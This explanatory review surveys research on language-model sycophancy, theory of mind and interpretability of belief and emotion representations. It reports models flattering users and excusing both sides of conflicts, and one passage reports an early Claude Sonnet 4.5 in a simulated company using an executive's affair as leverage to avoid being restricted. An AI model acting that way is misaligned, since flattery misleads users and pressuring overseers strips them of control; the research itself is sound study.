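A model's internal activity could show whether it forms an estimate of its user. In 2024 Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues found that they could read estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of an open chatbot, and that they could change its replies by changing these estimates. The chatbot therefore formed estimates of its user and used them, but they covered only broad categories. Someone's age and education are a poor guide to whether they want honest criticism of a poem they wrote.

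Yang and colleagues instead compared a model's activity when it chose the option that agreed with the user to its activity when it chose the other option, and used the difference to make the model more or less sycophantic. This difference represents a tendency to agree, which could work the same way whether or not the model has any idea of who is asking. Combining the two methods would be more informative, because researchers could then change only the model's estimate of the user and measure whether the tendency to agree changes with it.

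### How ELEPHANT measures protection of the user's self-image

A model can flatter a user who has not stated any opinion. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *ELEPHANT* and base their test on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A speaker can protect a listener's face by affirming the listener or by avoiding anything that challenges them.

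ELEPHANT has four measures. Validation means reassuring the user about their feelings or point of view, indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and framing means accepting the assumptions in the user's question. For each of these three, GPT-4o marks a reply as 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. A model's score on each is its average mark minus the average for human replies to the same questions. The fourth measure, moral sycophancy, is the share of conflicts in which the model tells both parties that they are not at fault.

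On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The models were indirect in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for people. The table compares six of the models, with the first three columns in percentage points above the human rate.

| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Told both sides they were not at fault |
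|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54 | 60 | 27 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52 | 35 | 16 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 78 | 34 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 32 | 22 | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56 | 73 | 30 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51 | 45 | 20 | 65% |

Reassuring a user is evidently different from taking her side, since Gemini and DeepSeek validated users about equally often but differed by 50 points in the last column.

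The human replies are a debatable standard. They come mostly from strangers online, who may be brisker than a friend, and a warm reply is often a good one. *FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT treats warmth as a sign of sycophancy. It used GPT-5.6-Luna to write deliberately cold replies, which did well on ELEPHANT's measures of validation, indirectness and framing. Most of them failed a separate test of whether a reply gave the user the right amount of validation.

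### When both sides of a conflict ask

The fourth measure avoids much of this problem. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each of these posters not at fault. The researchers used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's point of view, and had each model judge both versions. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the models told both people that they were not at fault.

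*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes favouring both sides as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgements. Cultural differences can't easily explain it, because a model with unusual norms might side with the wrong person but should do so consistently.

A model could still get a high score without adjusting to anyone. If it ignored the stories and cleared each narrator at random 69% of the time, it would clear both narrators in 48% of conflicts (0.69²), the average that Cheng and colleagues found. Some of the conflicts may also have had no clear culprit, and the models could only answer that the narrator was or was not at fault. A retelling from the other person's side can also leave out details that made that person look bad.

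Rewriting a post in the third person helps test whether a model responds differently when the user is the person involved. On posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, this reduced GPT-4o's validation from 76 to 32 percentage points above the human rate. But when GPT-4o judged both sides of a conflict, it still found neither at fault in 35% of cases, down from 40%. Talking to the person involved therefore had a large effect on GPT-4o's comforting tone but little effect on its leniency.

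An early version of the study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found that models were more likely to wrongly excuse posters who mentioned a husband or boyfriend than those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. The forum's own verdicts leaned the same way, but less strongly. The models were in a sense adjusting to the user, but they relied on a stereotype rather than on anything the user did or wanted.

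### How flattering replies affect users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one.

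Participants who received flattering replies felt more in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Neither result differed significantly between friendly and neutral replies, so the support itself seems to have mattered more than the tone. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

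In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. If Jill asks whether she was right to stop speaking to Lisa, a reply of this kind pleases Jill by supporting her and leaving out whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, although that inference might repair the friendship.

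Flattering advice can bring opposing views closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of choices on topics such as investing, sharing money and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive participants further apart.

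Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users allow for some flattery and learn from the rest of the advice. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the two groups no longer moved significantly closer together. Users also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

The two studies' apparent disagreement about whether people like flattery may come from their different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that was more likely to tell people they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which already favoured the user's side, with an even more flattering one. People may like moderate support and dislike both criticism and gushing. In that case, developers could please most users by finding the right average level of support, without fitting replies to each person.

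### Models in 2026

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each choice had two messages, one leaning toward each option. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. This tendency has shown no significant trend since 2024, and letting three of the models reason for longer hardly changed it.

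Models differ much more on stricter measures. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, the rate of inappropriate agreement without a user profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and some Claude models were close to zero. Current models commonly emphasise the user's side of an open question, but a model can do this and still correct her when she is wrong.

### Pleasing someone now and judging what is appropriate

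Sycophantic models are skilled at pleasing people in the moment, but most of that skill requires only knowing what people generally like. The matching profiles and the replies to sad users suggest that models adjust somewhat to the listener. No experiment has yet shown that they adjust because they predict how a particular person will feel.

One of ELEPHANT's experiments suggests that sycophancy is partly a failure of judgement, because models can change their manner on request but can't reliably tell when they should. Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating, less indirect or less accepting of the user's framing, but only where this was appropriate. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B tended to apply each instruction to nearly every message or to almost none. With these instructions, GPT-4o still validated both people in 97% of the two-sided conflicts, but it accepted both people's framing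 in only 3%.

A low rate of criticism is weak evidence of poor judgement, because a model that sees the user's mistake but gives kindness too much weight will produce the same reply as one that misses the mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants could correctly name the poet who wrote a famous poem, but the same assistants often went along with the error when a user credited the poem to someone else.

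## Whether correct answers amount to understanding

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model understands anything. A model that predicts an insult will hurt Jill's feelings might be reasoning about Jill, or it might be repeating what usually follows an insult in the stories it was trained on. Nor does a wrong answer prove that a model lacks knowledge, since an assistant can know who wrote a poem and still go along with a user who names the wrong poet.

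### The same answers or the same method

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about models to a difference in standards. When a model infers someone's state of mind from an action, researchers can ask whether it reaches the same answer as people do or whether it uses the same procedure to get there.

Hu and colleagues use multiplication to illustrate the difference between correct answers and understanding. A program could store the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 99, 9,801 in all, and look up each answer. On any test within that range, it would do as well as someone who can multiply, but it couldn't answer 213 × 261. If its developers then added that product to the table, its score would rise even though its method hadn't changed. Hu and colleagues warn that something similar can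 happen when companies update a model using test questions it got wrong.

A still stricter standard also requires the shared procedure to be theory-like. The model would need a general account of how states of mind cause behaviour, and would have to use it to infer states of mind from behaviour.

Whether a model counts as understanding depends on whether researchers require it to give the same answers as people or to reach them by the same procedure. GPT-4 met the first standard on ordinary false-belief stories. Critics who point to failures on altered stories are usually arguing that the procedure differs, which can be true even when the answers match. GPT-5 did not meet even the first standard when judging characters like Mary, who bought the mouldy Pringles, because its judgements differed from people's.

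Hu and colleagues prefer to compare the procedures that models and people use. One good reason to do so is that no test can cover every situation, and knowing how a model reaches its answers helps predict what it will do in untested ones. However, psychologists do not agree on what procedure people use, and people sometimes rely on memorised answers too. A different procedure can also work in as many cases. A calculator does not multiply as a schoolchild does, but it gets 213 × 261 right. For someone who wants advice from a chatbot, whether its method works in new cases matters more than whether people use the same method.

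### The argument that models cannot learn causes

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models have no theory of mind, however well they do on tests. In his view, theory of mind is a theory about causes, with principles such as "belief and desire combine to cause action", so a system can have one only if it understands causation. He argues that language models cannot learn causal relations from their training data.

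The claim about learning comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of knowledge. The lowest covers associations, or how often things occur together. The next covers interventions, or what would happen if someone changed one of them. The highest covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different. Pearl argues that no amount of data about associations is enough to reach the higher levels without some causal assumptions.

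Tiehen illustrates this with church records from Murcia in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a day in the month after the local church prayed for it than on other days. The economists who studied the records do not think the prayers caused the rain. Droughts led people to pray, and a long drought was likely to end in rain.

Someone deciding what to say to a friend faces the same problem. Suppose Jill is cheerful on half of all days, and her friends compliment her on 80% of her cheerful days and 20% of the others. Suppose also that compliments have no effect on her mood. The probability that she is cheerful on a day when she gets a compliment is

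P(cheerful | compliment) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If Lisa instead compliments Jill on days chosen at random, the probability that Jill is cheerful is P(cheerful | do(compliment)) = 0.5, where "do" marks an intervention. A record of Jill's moods and the compliments she receives is not enough to tell this case from one in which compliments do cheer her up.

The strongest reply to Tiehen is that a model's training text is not a record of this kind, because it includes people's accounts of what they tried and what happened, as well as their explanations. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that patterns in scientific writing follow real causes because the writers understand those causes. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that agents trained only by imitation learned to experiment and could do so correctly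 on causal structures new to them. Seeing other people's interventions helped, especially when they came with explanations.

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, compares training a language model to experimentation. Training exposes a model to words in a very wide range of contexts, and the model learns which differences between contexts matter, much as an experimenter learns which circumstances matter by varying one at a time. The comparison is imperfect because passages of ordinary text usually differ in many ways at once.

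Pearl may have softened his view. Tiehen cites a 2023 Amstat News interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, as evidence that Pearl applies the limit to language models. But the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* interprets the same interview as a partial concession that a strong enough learner can acquire causal knowledge from what people have written.

This reply doesn't contradict Pearl's mathematics, because the writers supply the causal assumptions, but it removes the reason for thinking that language models can never learn about causes. A sceptic can still argue, as *Causal Parrots* (2023) does, that models recite causal facts without working anything out. That claim has to be tested by experiments with new cases, because a theorem can't settle it in advance. The results so far are mixed. GPT-4 solved most of Kosinski's new stories along with their matched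 controls, but GPT-5 often mispredicted what people like Mary would do.

### Words for states of mind

Tiehen also has to explain how models pass so many tests without a theory of mind. He points out that the words for hidden states of mind are themselves visible. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as the word "crying". A model can learn which words go together without inferring that a hidden state causes the crying.

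Some results fit the explanation that models rely on mental vocabulary. The word "thinks" strongly affects their answers to false-belief stories, and they generally do best when a question mentions what someone believes. But o1-preview usually predicted behaviour correctly in SimpleToM, where neither the story nor the question about behaviour mentions a state of mind. Sahin and colleagues also shifted a model's answers about beliefs with a signal taken from Python code. Mental vocabulary therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the Python result gives no reason to think the model has a theory specifically about minds.

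Tiehen proposes a different kind of test. He argues that a model with a theory of mind should use it on the people it talks to, by lying, pleading or making threats to reach its goals, and he sees little sign of this. However, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, placed in a simulated company, used its knowledge of an executive's affair to try to stop him from restricting it. Even if models never behaved this way, that would be weak evidence that they lack understanding, because a model might understand people and have no goal that calls for threatening them.

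If Tiehen is right, models can't, strictly speaking, assert anything. On the account he favours, asserting something means trying to make a listener believe it by getting her to recognise that intention, which requires a concept of belief. He imagines a chatbot that answers a church's prayer requests with "Please God, make it rain", and argues that it would not be praying. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that called Jill's horrible curtains lovely would be neither complimenting her nor lying to her. But Jill could still believe the chatbot and miss the deadline for returning the curtains.

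### Re-creating a feeling or knowing how it works

Tiehen assumes that people understand each other by using a theory, a view called theory theory. Its main rival is simulation theory, which says that people use their own minds as a model of someone else's. To work out how Jill feels, Lisa imagines a friend insulting her curtains and notices how she reacts. She doesn't need to know any general principles about hurt feelings.

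People's mistakes suggest that they simulate other minds at least sometimes. In 2003 the psychologists Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely than those who hadn't to think that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. They had apparently projected their own thirst onto the hikers. If they had been applying a theory of thirst instead, exercise would not have changed their answers.

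Language models probably do not use their own reactions to predict other people's feelings. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) cites earlier work in which models judged other people's evaluations of a situation more accurately than they reported evaluations of their own. We would expect the opposite if they relied on their own reactions. This evidence is weak, though, because developers may have trained the models to talk about themselves in a particular way.

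A simulation theorist may conclude that a system without feelings can't understand them. A theory theorist replies that it is enough to know what causes a feeling and what it leads people to do, just as a cardiologist can understand heart attacks without having had one.

People born unable to feel pain offer a more direct test. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported that such patients knew as much as other people about which events are painful, and could recognise pain in faces. But when they watched videos of accidents that didn't show the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower than other people did. They had learned from other people most, but not all, of what there is to know about pain. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, so some may have drawn on other unpleasant feelings to make up for what they lacked. A language model may have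 no feelings to use in this way.

### What critics think artificial empathy lacks

Some critics accept that a machine may predict feelings well but deny that it has empathy. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, the psychologist Anat Perry argued that AI cannot convey what people value most in empathy. A friend who listens to someone's troubles chooses to spend some of their limited time and emotional effort on that person, whereas a chatbot can respond to everyone at once without giving anything up.

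Perry could be right even if a model predicted every feeling perfectly. A model could correctly predict that Jill wants somebody to feel sorry for her and still be unable to give her that. In experiments Perry published with Matan Rubin and colleagues in 2025, people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when they believed a person had written them. The words were equally perceptive either way, so the readers must also have valued something else.

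Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather made a related argument about medicine in 2022. They think a doctor needs to work out what a patient feels and also respond emotionally, partly because the emotional response directs the doctor's attention to what matters to the patient. On this view, a system without feelings would overlook things that a caring person would notice.

The SimpleToM results partly support this, since models often overlooked Mary's ignorance until they were prompted to consider what each person knew. People may usually notice such things through their feelings, but an instruction can partly serve the same purpose.

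### People who can predict feelings they do not share

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and disregard for others. Theory theorists can cite it as evidence that someone may know what others feel without feeling it too. In 1996 the psychologist James Blair and colleagues gave the Strange Stories to prisoners with and without psychopathy, and the two groups did about equally well. In 2003 Rebecca Richell and colleagues found no difference between such groups on a test of judging states of mind from photographs of eyes.

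In 2004, Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam gave faux pas stories to men with antisocial personality disorder, some of whom also had psychopathy. The men could detect and understand a faux pas but seemed indifferent to its effect on the listener. Dolan and Fullam attribute the men's lower scores to a lack of concern rather than an inability to take another person's point of view.

Other studies did find that people with psychopathy have difficulty inferring what others feel. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues reported in 2010 that offenders with psychopathic tendencies were worse at inferring feelings but not thoughts, much like patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. In 2012 Amy Dawel and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that psychopathy was associated with difficulty recognising several emotions in faces and voices.

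The difference may lie partly in whether a test tells people to consider someone else. In 2018 Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers showed prisoners pictures of a room with dots on the walls and a figure who could see only some of them. Most people take longer to count the dots they can see when the figure sees a different number. Prisoners with stronger psychopathic traits slowed down less, although they could take the figure's point of view when asked. Similarly, GPT-4o seldom took Mary's ignorance into account until a prompt told it to.

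This resemblance is only in the pattern of answers. People with psychopathy have some feelings, such as anger and frustration, and have lived among other people since birth, so they cannot show what a system with no feelings at all could learn. But they do show that high scores on tests of inferring feelings are poor evidence of concern for others. A chatbot that can tell which remark will hurt Jill could use that knowledge to avoid the remark or to hurt her on purpose.

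### Whether a model uses the same parts to infer beliefs and meanings

If a model has one general picture of other minds, it should use some of the same parts to work out what people believe and what they mean. Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, such as taking "it's cold in here" as a request to turn on the heating. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, February 2026) examines whether the two abilities share parts of a model.

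One study compared the scores of 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of questions about pragmatic reasoning. The correlation between the two was 0.68, so differences in one score account for about 46% (0.68²) of the variation in the other. This could be because models that are good at one task tend to be good at most others. But theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on tests of grammar and basic inference did.

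The researchers then examined the internal activity of 20 of the models, using a method from brain imaging. They gave the models pairs of stories in which only one story required thinking about a mind. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them while he is out. In the other, a transit agency changes a bus route after printing the timetable. The researchers identified the units, or individual elements of the network, whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story. They set these units, up to 1% of the total, to zero and tested the models again. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units whose activity differed least.

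On average across all the models and sets of stories, removing the selected units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning more than removing the control units did. Scores on grammar and basic inference did not clearly fall. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning share parts.

Removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical analysis, only 0.06 more than removing the control units. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual in such an analysis, a model that originally scored 70% would score about 64.5% without the selected units and 65.9% without the control units. Most of the drop therefore had little to do with which units the researchers removed.

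They also predicted that pragmatic reasoning would be harmed more than basic language skills, but the results did not clearly show this. Only three of the eight methods for selecting units showed the expected difference from the control. One of the unsuccessful methods used stories about irony and deceit, which should have been the closest to pragmatic reasoning.

Removing the selected units harmed models' ability to track objects in a text about as much as it harmed their theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. This fits the overlap Sahin and colleagues found between beliefs, photographs and code. The two social abilities may overlap because both require a model to track changing facts, rather than because it has a general picture of other minds.

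The two studies do not rule out parts of a model that are specific to minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for units that respond differently to beliefs and printed timetables, and Sahin and colleagues found attention heads that process beliefs and photographs in the same way, but a model could contain both kinds of component.

### Changing what a model represents about a belief

Setting units to zero is crude because it can damage several abilities at once. Researchers can instead alter one representation and see which answers change. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* with passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

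They found that the models stored the colour and selected the point of view separately. When they replaced the representation of the colour with one from another passage, the answer changed to the new colour, whether the question was about Anna's belief or about reality. The stored colour was therefore not tied to either point of view. A second representation, active when the question was asked, determined whether the model answered from Anna's belief or from the facts. Changing it could switch the answer from "blue" to "red" without inserting a colour from another passage. The result held in three families of models.

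Sahin and colleagues found a similar selection in stories. When they added the signal for a false belief to a story in which the character had seen the object move, the heads that retrieve the answer attended more to the object's old location. Removing the signal from a false-belief story had the opposite effect.

A model that works like this could represent both the mould and Mary's ignorance of it, and still use the wrong one when asked whether she behaved reasonably. That would explain why reminders help so much. But Steele and colleagues used short passages and asked only what someone thinks or what is true. They did not ask models to predict or judge anyone's behaviour.

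### Changing what a model represents about an emotion

Other experiments have altered representations related to emotions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) drew on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how people evaluate a situation. After something bad happens, a person is more likely to feel guilty if she thinks she caused it and angry if she thinks someone else did.

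When Tak and colleagues strengthened a Llama model's representation of a person's own responsibility, its answers shifted from sadness towards guilt. This is some evidence that the model infers a feeling from what would cause it, which is close to the theory-like procedure in Hu and colleagues' strictest standard. However, the model was small, with about a billion parameters, and the researchers analysed only stories where it had already chosen the same emotion as the human label.

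Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, make the bolder claim that emotional understanding drives success on questions about beliefs. They altered the internal activity of another small model, Gemma-3-4B, which raised its accuracy on these questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Activity associated with perceiving emotions rose at the same time, while activity associated with questioning and analysis fell. But this correlation doesn't show that emotional understanding caused the improvement, and the altered model still got more than half the questions wrong.

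Emotion representations can also change how a model treats the person it is talking to. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity typical of each emotion. These patterns changed when researchers varied only the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking, so they did not depend only on emotional words.

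Strengthening the patterns for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher. In one test, a user was frightened that their paintings seemed to predict disasters. Claude normally explained that people notice coincidences and forget the misses, and suggested testing the idea with a dated painting. Strengthening "loving" led it to call the paintings a gift and encourage the user to paint happier scenes, while weakening "loving" led it to reject the idea more bluntly than usual.

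*Social Priors* (2026) reports a comparable effect on trust. Strengthening emotion-related patterns in Qwen3-32B changed how much the model would transfer to someone else.

These experiments show that emotion representations affect how models behave towards others, but not that the models were considering how the other person would feel. The patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened mostly follow the emotion relevant to whoever is speaking. They also found separate patterns for the other speaker's emotions, but did not report changing those in the sycophancy test.

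The results also do not establish that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that they do. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Simulation theorists would probably find the comparison apt but incomplete, because an actor has had feelings of her own.

A closer test of social judgement would change only what the model represents about Lisa's knowledge, then ask how hurt Jill will be and how much Lisa is to blame. If the model judges Lisa by what she knew, it should blame her more when the altered representation has her knowing that the curtains were new. It should expect Jill to be hurt either way.
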